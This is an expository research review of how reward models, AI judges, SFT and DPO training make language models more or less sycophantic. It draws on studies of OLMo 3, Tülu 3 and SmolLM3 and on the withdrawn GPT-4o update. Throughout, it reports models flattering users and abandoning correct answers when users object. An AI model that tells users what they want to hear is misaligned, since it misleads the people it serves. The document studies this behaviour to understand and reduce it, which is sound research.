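Papadatos and Freedman, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tested feedback sycophancy with two public reward models. They asked for comments on a poem in prompts where the user said they liked it, said they disliked it, or gave no opinion. They calculated how often comments were more positive when the user liked the poem than when the user gave no opinion, then subtracted how often comments were more positive when the user disliked it than when the user gave no opinion. A model that ignored the user's opinion would have a difference near zero.

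| Reward model | Form of sycophancy | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2's | Feedback | Increased | Increased |
| Claude 2's | Mimicry | Decreased | Increased |
| Claude 2's | Answer | Decreased | No reported increase |
| Starling-RM | Feedback on poems | Decreased | Slight increase |
| UltraRM | Feedback on poems | Increased | Not tested |

Using a reward model can reduce flattery rather than encourage it. The chatbot Starling-LM is OpenChat-3.5 trained further against the reward model Starling-RM. On 200 poems, Starling-LM's comments were more positive than its comments to a user who gave no opinion 70 percent of the time when the user liked the poem and 7 percent when the user disliked it, a gap of 63 points. Yet when Papadatos and Freedman used Starling-RM to select among OpenChat-3.5's answers, the gap shrank as the number of answers to choose from increased.

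They offer two possible explanations. Starling-RM learned only from AI-generated preferences, so it may have avoided some human bias, although the AI that supplied those preferences tended to be sycophantic itself. Or Starling-RM, at 7 billion parameters, may have been too small to learn that judges reward flattery. UltraRM, which increased the gap, has 13 billion parameters and learned partly from human preferences, so comparing the two models doesn't show whether size or data explains the difference. Shapira and colleagues found similar tilts in models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, which doesn't support the size explanation.

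The slight increase from OpenChat-3.5 to Starling-LM may be chance. It was measured on 100 poems, so the sampling error on a rate near 70 percent is about 9 points in either direction. The change in mimicry under Claude 2's reward model also has several possible causes. Reinforcement learning optimizes more strongly than choosing the best of 32 samples, so it could find rare, high-scoring flattery that 32 samples usually miss. It also changes the model's behaviour on a broad mix of prompts, so agreement that was rewarded when users were right could spread to cases where they were wrong. The two tests also started from different models. Sharma and colleagues leave the interaction between reward model and optimization method to future work.

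"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" compared two scorers for best-of-N sampling. One was Claude 2's reward model, and the other was the same reward model with a user request for truthful answers added to the conversation it read. The second scorer consistently selected less sycophantic responses. A reward model can therefore lower sycophancy relative to the starting model and still leave more of it than a better scorer would.

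In a test with 266 common misconceptions, Claude 2's reward model scored a sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another reward model to choose each one from 4,096 samples.

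In the final experiment, Claude 2's reward model selected the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the selected answers were still sycophantic. With an ideal scorer that always ranked truthful answers highest, the figure would have been about 25 percent, presumably because none of the samples for those misconceptions was truthful. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic answer even though a truthful one was available.

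### Rewards from a judge with written instructions

When an AI judge's scores take the place of a trained reward model, the judge's written instructions, or rubric, can themselves encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this effect. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt and the judge scores them all. Each response then receives a signal

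(its score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

and training makes responses with a positive signal more probable. Dividing by the standard deviation largely removes the scale of the scores, so even a slight preference for agreement can have a strong effect when the responses differ in little else.

The researchers started with 3,602 values that people or AI models had expressed in conversations, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and selected 20 because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. The instructions to Claude Opus didn't mention sycophancy, but its rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

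After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately on 39.88 percent of test prompts, compared with 36.93 percent for those trained on the opposite rubrics. The difference averaged 2.95 percentage points. The models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. A model trained with a neutral judge did so on 37.89 percent of prompts, so emphasizing the values added about 2 points and emphasizing their opposites removed about 1.

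The difference grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, and might have grown further with longer training. The researchers chose values that were likely to produce this difference, so it should not be taken as an estimate of the usual effect of AI judges. When they selected 20 values at random, some rubrics increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

Sycophancy from this source can arise without any error in learning from human preferences, because the rubric rewards it. Replacing a trained reward model with an AI judge would not remove it. DPO might not either, if the same judge labelled the preference pairs with the same rubric.

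### The GPT-4o update

The withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that reward signals can also cause sycophancy in a deployed product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

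OpenAI attributed the problem partly to a change in the rewards. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal's influence. If so, the primary signal had probably been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weight of each signal can reverse the result. Suppose the primary signal has a tilt of −1 on the camper's question and the thumbs signal has a tilt of +2. If the thumbs signal makes up 20 percent of the total reward, the combined tilt is −0.4, and at β = 0.1 the ideal policy agrees with the camper less than 1 percent of the time. If its share rises to 40 percent, the combined tilt is +0.2 and the policy agrees 76 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how a team could add a generally useful signal and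 get a much more sycophantic model.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations before release missed the update's sycophancy, and that some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off". Users in A/B tests rated the new model favourably, and OpenAI released it. Their reaction suggests that the thumbs signal reflected something users liked, at least at first. If that is right, the bias came more from the feedback than from a reward model's errors in predicting it, and training directly on the same feedback could have caused similar behaviour.

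The exact cause is uncertain. According to *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its 'sychophant-y' ChatGPT update*, a news report, OpenAI said that changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data may together have tipped the model towards sycophancy. Without a version that included only one of these changes, nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed. The planned fixes don't isolate the cause either, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists changes to both training techniques and system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. OpenAI also published no comparison with a model trained on the same feedback by DPO. The incident is therefore evidence that a badly chosen reward can cause sycophancy, but not that a method without a separate reward model would have prevented it.

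## How DPO training changes sycophancy

DPO can more than double the rate at which a model gives up correct answers under pressure, or cut that rate almost to zero. In the most detailed study so far, the outcome depended largely on which teacher models wrote the chosen and rejected responses. The preference pairs contained almost no sycophancy that a developer could have found and removed.

### From 12 to 32 percent

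The evidence comes mainly from OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two families of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released each model as it stood after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so outside researchers can test what each stage changed. RLVR rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

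*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. The model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions. The user then objects in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to claims that a textbook or an expert disagrees, but never suggests another answer. A switch to a wrong answer counts as sycophantic. The researchers asked 1,000 questions with each objection and averaged the results.

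For a fair comparison, the study used only questions that all 49 models had answered correctly at first. Just 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions qualified, and many of these concern simple facts. Models may give in more often on harder questions, where they are less sure of the answer.

| OLMo-3-7B after | Gives in to the user | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.5% | 56.3% |
| DPO | 31.6% | 57.5% |
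| RLVR | 33.0% | 58.0% |

The model's accuracy rose slightly, so a loss of knowledge does not explain why it gave in more often. Most of its other results also improved, although its scores on two of the three coding benchmarks fell slightly. According to the developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the DPO stage nearly doubled the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, from 21.8 to 43.3 percent. A developer who tracked only such benchmarks would not have noticed that the model was giving in more often.

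RLVR left the rate almost unchanged, although this stage used a language model's scores as well as checkable answers. The model scored responses to general chat prompts, which made up about 50,000 of the 172,000 prompts.

The rates behind this average varied widely with the wording of the objection. The SFT model gave in 0 to 65 percent of the time, and the DPO model 0 to 92 percent. Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that named a wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?" The SFT model gave in to these 97.5 percent of the time and the DPO model 96.7 percent, so DPO had little room to increase the rate. The doubling therefore applies to users who object without proposing an alternative. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found small or mixed changes on other sycophancy tests during the DPO stages of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

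### How OLMo 3's developers made the pairs

OLMo 3's DPO dataset contains about 260,000 pairs of three kinds, and people did not choose between the responses in any of them.

- In about 125,000 pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth of its size, wrote the rejected one. No judge compared them, and the larger model's response always won.
- In another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 open models.
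- The remaining 10,000 pairs are conversations with several turns, in which the two versions differ only in the last reply. A stronger model wrote the chosen reply and a weaker model the rejected one.

The strong-against-weak pairs follow an idea from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when the chosen one is weak. OLMo 3's developers found that contrast mattered for the judged pairs as well. Their first version of that dataset did not improve on an older one, probably because most of the models in the pool were good and their responses were too similar. They then included responses from weak models for every prompt and used the worst response as the rejected one.

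These choices raised the model's average score on a set of benchmarks from 51.9 points after SFT to 57.4 with the improved judged pairs, 57.6 with the strong-against-weak pairs, and 60.4 with both. The developers also limited the length difference between the two responses to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn pairs, to stop the model from learning to be verbose. They had no similar filter for differences in how the teachers respond to pressure.

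When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model on each half of the dataset separately, its sycophancy rate rose to 21 percent with the judged pairs and to 35 percent with the strong-against-weak pairs. The second rate is higher than the full dataset's, so the strong-against-weak pairs were the main cause of the increase.

### Sycophancy follows the difference between the teachers

Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 13.6 percent of the time, and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.6 percent. Blank and colleagues suspected that OLMo 3 had learned this difference, so they swapped the labels, making Qwen3-0.6B's responses the chosen ones and Qwen3-32B's the rejected ones. The trained model gave in 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for the SFT model. The prompts, responses and training method were the same, so the labels must have determined the direction of the change.

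Swapping the labels would not be a practical remedy because MMLU accuracy fell from 56.3 percent before DPO to 39.3 percent after it. Part of the drop came from the model copying Qwen3-0.6B's wordy style, which often made it run out of space before answering.

The researchers then trained 15 new models on the same prompts, with responses from different pairs of teachers. Both teachers in a pair always came from the same family: Qwen3, OLMo 2 or Llama 3. The researchers compared each trained model's sycophancy rate with

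ln( chosen teacher's rate / rejected teacher's rate )

This log-ratio explained 76 percent of the variation between the trained models (R² = 0.76). The pairs below, each tested in both directions, show where it works and where it fails. These figures come from the appendix, which gives 38.1 percent for the original pair instead of 35.

| Chosen teacher (its own rate) | Rejected teacher (its own rate) | Trained model |
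|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (24.2%) | Llama-3.1-8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

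How sycophantic a trained model becomes depends on how the chosen teacher compares with the rejected one, so the model does not simply copy the chosen teacher. A model trained to prefer Qwen3-32B became almost three times as sycophantic as Qwen3-32B itself, while sycophancy in a model trained to prefer the far more sycophantic OLMo-2-7B rose only to 17.9 percent.

Teacher size is a possible alternative explanation, because larger teachers are often more sycophantic. But in the OLMo 2 pair, the smaller teacher is more sycophantic, and preferring it led to the higher rate. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B give in about equally often, yet preferring the larger model roughly doubled the SFT model's rate, and preferring the smaller one halved it. Something else that differs between larger and smaller models must therefore also have an effect.

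The strong overall fit depends heavily on Qwen3-0.6B, which almost never gives in and so produces extreme ratios. Without the six pairs that include it, the log-ratio explains only about 18 percent of the variation in the published rates. The remaining teachers differ much less, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The experiments are good evidence that a large difference between teachers transfers to the trained model, but the formula predicts poorly when the teachers are similar.

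### Why DPO learns a ratio

Blank and colleagues justify the log-ratio by noting which reward best explains the labels when one teacher writes every chosen response. A short derivation shows why. Let C be the teacher that writes every chosen response and R the teacher that writes every rejected one. Write p_C(y) and p_R(y) for their probabilities of giving response y to a certain prompt. Given two responses, one from each teacher, the probability that C wrote y₁ is, by Bayes' rule,

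p_C(y₁) · p_R(y₂) / [ p_C(y₁) · p_R(y₂) + p_C(y₂) · p_R(y₁) ]

Dividing the top and bottom by p_C(y₁) · p_R(y₂) turns this into

σ( log[p_C(y₁)/p_R(y₁)] − log[p_C(y₂)/p_R(y₂)] )

Because C's response always wins, this is also the probability that y₁ is the chosen response. It has the form of the Bradley–Terry model, with log(p_C/p_R) as the score. With enough data and capacity, DPO's implicit reward settles on that score, and the trained policy becomes

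π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · ( p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x) )^{1/β} / Z(x)

DPO makes a response more probable if C is more likely than R to write it. This formula has no term for quality, so the same is true whether the reason is accuracy, formatting or flattery.

Suppose C agrees with the camper 20 percent of the time and R agrees 5 percent of the time. Both teachers usually correct the mistake, but C's odds of agreeing are 4.75 times R's. If the reference model agrees 30 percent of the time and β is 1, DPO raises agreement to 67 percent. SFT on the same chosen responses would instead lower agreement towards C's own rate of 20 percent.

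OLMo 3's developers used a variant of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, with β set to 5. For two responses of 200 tokens, this is equivalent to ordinary DPO with β = 0.025, so the penalty for drifting from the reference model is weaker than it would be in ordinary DPO with β = 5.

The derivation covers only prompts that appear in the dataset, and OLMo 3's pairs contain almost no objections from users. The model must therefore have learned something from other prompts that also changed how it responds to objections. What it learned is unknown, but it may have learned to pay more attention to the user's latest message. Qwen3-0.6B gives in to only 0.6 percent of bare objections but to 59 percent of those that name a wrong option. It may therefore hold firm because it fails to take in the objection, rather than because it is confident in its answer. A model trained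 to avoid its style might then become more responsive to users in general. The published experiments do not test this explanation.

### Why one pair of teachers transfers more than a pool

Developers who use the same two teachers throughout a dataset make any habit that separates them a clue to the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how useful such a clue is. If C shows some feature in a share p_C of its responses and R in a share p_R, a guess based on that feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

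½ + ½ · |p_C − p_R|

If teacher C writes the chosen responses and opens 40 percent of them with a compliment, while teacher R writes the rejected ones and does so 10 percent of the time, the compliment alone identifies the chosen response 65 percent of the time, counting random guesses when both or neither has one. Collecting more pairs from the same teachers does not weaken this clue. A habit can also be a strong clue for one type of prompt, such as requests for personal advice, yet appear harmless across the whole dataset because it is more common in the rejected responses to other prompts.

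When responses come from a pool of teacher models, the model that compliments users more often sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so compliments become a less reliable clue to which response was chosen. They remain a clue if the models that compliment more also write better responses. Blank and colleagues offer this as a reason even the judged half of OLMo 3's data raised sycophancy. Judges choose responses from more capable models, and those models also tend to give in to users more often.

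Curci and colleagues tested the general mechanism but did not measure sycophancy. In maths responses from one pair of teachers, formatting alone perfectly separated chosen from rejected responses. DPO models trained on single-pair data became much better at telling chosen from rejected responses than models trained on judged data from many teachers, but they gained less on benchmarks. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model improved by 4.8 points on average with the judged data and lost 0.1 points with the single-pair data.

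This disagrees with the OLMo 3 developers' finding that strong-against-weak pairs alone worked as well as judged ones. The two groups used different prompts and mostly smaller or older models, so it is hard to say how much quality a developer would lose by avoiding single pairs. Using more teachers without a judge recovered part of the loss for three of the four models Curci and colleagues tested.

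### Other losses have the same effect

Other methods that learn from a contrast between good and bad responses also raised sycophancy. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B's SFT model on the full OLMo 3 dataset with six alternatives to DPO:

| Method | How it uses the responses | Gives in | Unreadable second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Imitates the chosen responses | 21.3% | 0% |
| DPO | Widens the gap between chosen and rejected | 31.6% | 6% |
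| APO-Zero | Raises chosen and lowers rejected | 32.4% | 11% |
| KTO | Treats each response separately as good or bad | 33.6% | 14% |
| SimPO | Compares average log-probabilities, without a reference model | 39.2% | 7% |
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap | 42.4% | 27% |
| ORPO | Adds a contrast to SFT, without a reference model | 44.1% | 0.1% |
| APO-Down | Lowers both, rejected more than chosen | 44.5% | 49% |

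The last column includes all 17 objections and shows how often the researchers could not extract an answer. So many answers are missing for APO-Down and IPO that their figures are unreliable, but ORPO's rate does not have this problem. The researchers also used different learning rates and values of β for different methods, so the table does not rank them fairly. For IPO, the paper cites a different method with the same abbreviation, which leaves some doubt about which loss the researchers used.

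SFT on the chosen responses raised the sycophancy rate by 8.8 points, less than half of DPO's 19.1. This shows that the contrast between chosen and rejected responses did not cause all of DPO's increase, and that some of it came from the chosen responses themselves.

### The pairs contain almost no visible sycophancy

Blank and colleagues found no examples in the dataset of models giving in, which would have been an obvious explanation for the increase. Only 4 percent of the pairs have more than one turn, and only 11 pairs include a factual correction from the user. In those 11, the user was typically asking for something the previous response had missed, and both responses complied.

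They also checked whether the chosen responses were more agreeable in general. Claude Sonnet 5 scored how far each response endorsed the user's position, without knowing which response was chosen. On average, the chosen responses were very slightly less agreeable. The researchers then looked at pairs in which only one response agreed with the user:

| The user's position | Pairs in which only one response agreed | Agreeing response was chosen |
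|---|---|---|
| True | 1,481 | 87.3% |
| Unverifiable | 822 | 49.6% |
| False | 3,761 | 10.6% |

After training on this dataset, the model became more than twice as likely to abandon correct answers when a user objected. A developer who relied on the audits of stated beliefs described earlier would have missed this problem, because the dataset is excellent by their standards. It rewards agreement with users who are right and penalizes agreement with users who are wrong, so training on it should teach a model to correct the camper's mistake.

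If a small group of preference pairs caused the sycophancy, removing them should reduce it. The researchers tried to find such a group using probe-based data attribution. They measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activity on the sycophancy test, then looked for pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed in the same direction. In earlier work, removing the top 30,000 pairs had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63 percent, but removing up to 60,000 pairs had little effect on sycophancy.

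Another technique, logit-linear selection, picks the pairs whose chosen responses a given instruction favours most. The researchers used an instruction to yield to social pressure and selected 25,000 pairs. Training on these pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random pairs. With OLMo 3's own training settings, there was no difference. The technique did work on an older dataset, Tülu 2.5. Giving in to social pressure is a specific behaviour, since telling the model to yield raised its rate of giving in from 22.6 to 38.6 percent, but telling it to be "extremely sycophantic" and always agree raised the rate by only 0.8 points.

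The amount of data had a clearer effect. The rate reached 14 percent after training on 10,000 randomly sampled strong-against-weak pairs, 27 percent after 50,000 and 33 percent after 100,000. Each pair apparently contributes a little, so a developer would have to discard most of the dataset to prevent the increase. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Goodfire, also reports that changing only the data or the loss failed to control this form of sycophancy in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

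### Tülu 3, where DPO lowered the rate

Tülu-3-8B went through the same three stages as OLMo-3-7B, but its official DPO stage made it slightly less likely to give in to bare objections. A GPT model judged all the preference pairs used in that stage, and the responses came from a varied pool of models. Blank and colleagues could not calculate the average sycophancy of these models because the dataset does not record which model wrote each response.

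They then trained Tülu 3's SFT model twice more, once on OLMo 3's pairs and once on Tülu 3's own prompts with new responses. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones.

| Tülu-3-8B | Gives in to a bare objection | Gives in when the user names a wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| After official DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| After official RLVR | 5.3% | 65.7% |
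| After DPO on OLMo 3's pairs | 28.6% | 60.8% |
| After DPO on Tülu 3's prompts with the Qwen teachers | 27.0% | 59.7% |

For bare objections, the difference between 7.0 and 27.0 percent is strong evidence that the responses in the training pairs affect sycophancy. Both models started from the same SFT model and were trained with DPO on the same prompts, although the training settings may have differed. The difference is also evidence against the paper's suggestion that sycophancy is "a feature of the method itself". DPO reduced the rate with Tülu 3's pairs and nearly eliminated it in OLMo 3 when the labels were reversed.

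The last column shows that when the user named a wrong option ("isn't it B?"), every version of DPO lowered the rate by about 10 points, including the versions that made the model more likely to give in to bare objections ("are you sure?"). The additional prompts make a difference for Tülu 3, although Blank and colleagues argue that they do not affect the paper's conclusions because models keep mostly the same order. Across all 17 objections, retraining raised Tülu 3's rate from 32.6 percent to between 38.5 and 40 percent, far less than a doubling.

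### Pairs designed to reward or discourage flattery

Training on deliberately sycophantic pairs tests more directly whether DPO teaches a model the behavior favored in its training pairs. *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* (Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira, 2025), a Stanford student project, used Gemma 3 12B to write flattering responses to UltraFeedback prompts. These became the chosen responses, paired with the original rejected ones. After only 100 training steps, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model praised users at length and often neglected their questions. GPT-4o mini, used as the judge, rated it below every other version for helpfulness, relevance, factuality and harmlessness.

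The project did not measure sycophancy directly, and its comparison with ordinary DPO is unfair because the flattering version used β = 0.0075, the ordinary version used β = 0.1, and the two trained for different lengths of time. Training on ordinary pairs at such a low β might also have damaged a model this small. Still, the output shows that DPO does not inherently prevent a model from learning flattery when the pairs openly reward it.

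*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used DPO in the opposite direction, training Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-IT on trivia pairs that rewarded disagreeing with a mistaken user. The experiment tested whether an internal detector of sycophancy would still work after training. As a control, it trained other copies on the same prompts with the chosen and rejected labels shuffled at random. This control is useful beyond that experiment because it shows how much of a change comes from DPO training itself rather than from the preferences. Blank and colleagues had no such control, although their reversed labels serve part of the same purpose.

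### Would pairs labelled by people have the same effect?

Blank and colleagues trained only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters from two families, and tested one kind of sycophancy with multiple-choice questions. Their margins of error, mostly below one point, account for the choice of questions but not for variation between training runs, so a difference of a few points between two models could be chance. The gap between 38.1 and 0.6 percent is too large to be explained that way.

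The greater difficulty is applying the results to human preferences. Models wrote all the responses, and either a model or a rule about size chose between them. The results therefore cannot show that people's preferences made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, only that a model can become more sycophantic without any human preference for flattery in its DPO data.

Human labels might not prevent the same transfer, because models usually write the responses that people compare. If people prefer the responses of stronger models, and stronger models give in more often, the chosen responses will come disproportionately from sycophantic teachers. The effect should be weaker than in OLMo 3's data, since people do not choose the same model every time. It should largely vanish if one model writes both responses, because both then come from the same teacher. Even then, the labelers' own preference for agreement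 could raise sycophancy, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found such a preference in human preference data. Researchers have not yet separated these two causes by having people label responses from teachers with known rates of sycophancy.

Blank and colleagues also did not train a reward model on any of these pairs. In theory, RLHF with such a reward model should pass on the same ratio between the teachers as DPO, because the two methods have the same optimum in the ideal case. But the increase appeared on objections that the pairs hardly cover, where an explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward can generalize differently. PPO with a reward model trained on the Qwen pairs could therefore make OLMo-3-7B more or less likely to give in than DPO does.

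## How much sycophancy is present before preference training

In a study of three open training pipelines, models were on average about as sycophantic after SFT as after preference training. Replacing DPO with RLHF could not have prevented the sycophancy already present after SFT, although either method might have reduced it. OLMo 3 was a clear exception to the average. Its DPO stage raised its sycophancy score on all three of the study's tests, and more than doubled it on a test in which users object without suggesting another answer.

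### Measuring what each stage adds

Researchers can find out when a chatbot became sycophantic by running the same test with the same judge on every checkpoint, the copy of a model that some developers release after each training stage. Testing only the finished chatbot can't show this. The difference between two consecutive scores is the change made by the stage between them. Suppose a chatbot agrees with the mistaken camper 20 percent of the time after pretraining, 35 percent after SFT and 39 percent after preference training. Preference training then added 4 percentage points, and about 90 percent of the final rate was already present before that stage.

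*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) provided early evidence that dialogue models echo users' stated opinions, and tracked this behaviour during RLHF training. Preference training later became the usual explanation for sycophancy. According to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang et al.), researchers widely repeated this explanation but rarely tested it against earlier training stages.

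### Three pipelines and three tests

Yang and colleagues tested the checkpoints of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face, along with OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B. They used three tests of sycophancy:

- SycEval asks 500 maths and 500 medical questions. When the model answers correctly, another model invents a wrong answer and argues for it, in versions that range from a plain contradiction to a fabricated citation. The score is the share of these rebuttals that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.
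- The opinion tests come from Perez and colleagues. A user describes their background and views, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question of politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the share of clear answers that side with the user, so 50 percent is neutral.
- ELEPHANT, the test of social sycophancy described earlier, covers requests for advice and statements that contain questionable assumptions. The score averages four of its rates for validation, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's framing.

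| Test | Model | Base model | After SFT | After preference stage | Change in preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | −5.4 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | +3.3 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | −5.8 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 0.0 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | +2.2 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | +7.2 |
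| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | −2.4 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | +4.0 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | −0.8 |

In every row, the score after SFT is at least 92 percent of the score after the preference stage. That stage raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others, by 3.6 points on average. Across all nine, the score rose by only 0.3 points on average.

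SFT had no uniform effect either. It raised the advice scores in all three models, but raised the opinion score only in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. SmolLM3's opinion score fell from 96.1 percent to 91.8 percent in SFT. It had reached the higher figure in mid-training, a late phase of pretraining that uses a smaller, selected set of data. On SycEval, all three models scored lower after SFT than their base models, although SmolLM3 had scored even lower, 24.5 percent, just before SFT. The base scores are less reliable because base models often fail to write a coherent reply. On ELEPHANT, only 15 to 48 percent of their responses passed a check for coherence and relevance, and the scores in the table are based only on those.

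The largest late increase came after preference training, during RLVR, when OLMo 3's opinion score rose 11.7 points, from 81.8 to 93.5 percent. This was more than the combined increase from SFT and DPO. A developer who compared only the base and finished models might have blamed DPO for it.

### What the averages leave out

The 92 percent figure overstates how much of the sycophancy was present before preference training, because it counts agreement that is not sycophantic. A model that ignored the user's views would still score about 50 percent on the opinion tests. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above that baseline after SFT and 42 points above it after DPO, so 83 percent of its excess agreement was present before DPO. For OLMo 3, 68 percent of the finished model's excess agreement was present after SFT.

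Three of the four increases came from OLMo 3, whose score rose on all three tests. Tülu 3's score rose on one test and SmolLM3's on none. This fits the earlier evidence that the effect of a DPO stage depends on its preference pairs. The average change across the three pipelines is near zero, which doesn't describe any of them well.

ELEPHANT's single score doesn't show the larger changes within each model. On Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, OLMo 3's DPO stage raised the rate of validation from 74.0 to 87.6 percent and the rate of avoiding direct guidance from 65.8 to 83.9 percent, but it lowered the rate of accepting the poster's framing from 87.7 to 70.5 percent.

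The combined score leaves out the last two of these rates. If all seven published rates are weighted equally, OLMo 3's increase shrinks from 4.0 to 1.2 points, and Tülu 3's small decrease becomes an increase of 1.5 points. The preference stage would then have raised sycophancy in five of nine comparisons instead of four. The exact count is less important than its sensitivity to how the score is calculated.

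In a further test, models gave a one-word verdict on the same posts. SmolLM3 sided with the poster on 81.7 percent of them after SFT and 54.2 percent after its preference stage. Unreadable answers, which counted as not sycophantic, rose from 10.9 to 17.4 percent, but this increase explains only a minority of the drop. A preference stage can therefore remove much of the sycophancy present after SFT.

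### Does the SFT data explain it?

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They gave each finished model 450 opinion questions, once with an answer that agreed with the user and once with an answer that disagreed. They subtracted the model's average internal activity for the disagreeing answers from its average for the agreeing ones to get a "sycophancy direction". They then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated this direction.

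To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers added it to the models' activity while the models answered 20 new prompts. On a 100-point scale, a judge's sycophancy ratings rose by 26.5 points for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3, but only 0.8 for OLMo 3. Subtracting the direction did affect OLMo 3, lowering its rating by 11 points.

On average, preference data activated the direction about as strongly as SFT data in SmolLM3, more strongly in OLMo 3 and less strongly in Tülu 3. But SFT used about 43 times as many examples in SmolLM3, 17 times as many in OLMo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu 3. The four datasets with the highest average scores in each pipeline were SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that models probably get most of their exposure to sycophantic material during SFT.

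The examples behind these scores weaken that conclusion. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of maths word problems about named people. In a typical example, a farmer weighs his cattle to check a news report, and the response sets out the calculation. High-scoring data also tended to contain words such as "pleased" and "glad". The direction may respond partly to a friendly tone or to the presence of a character, neither of which teaches a model to accept false claims.

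Counting examples is also of little use for judging DPO's effect, because a pair of equally flattering responses doesn't directly train the model to favour flattery, however high their average score. Yang and colleagues did find that chosen responses activated the direction more than rejected ones in all three pipelines. For OLMo 3, this appears to conflict with Blank and colleagues' finding that chosen responses were very slightly less agreeable. The two measures differ, however, because Blank and colleagues' judge had instructions to ignore politeness, praise and warmth unless they endorsed the user's position.

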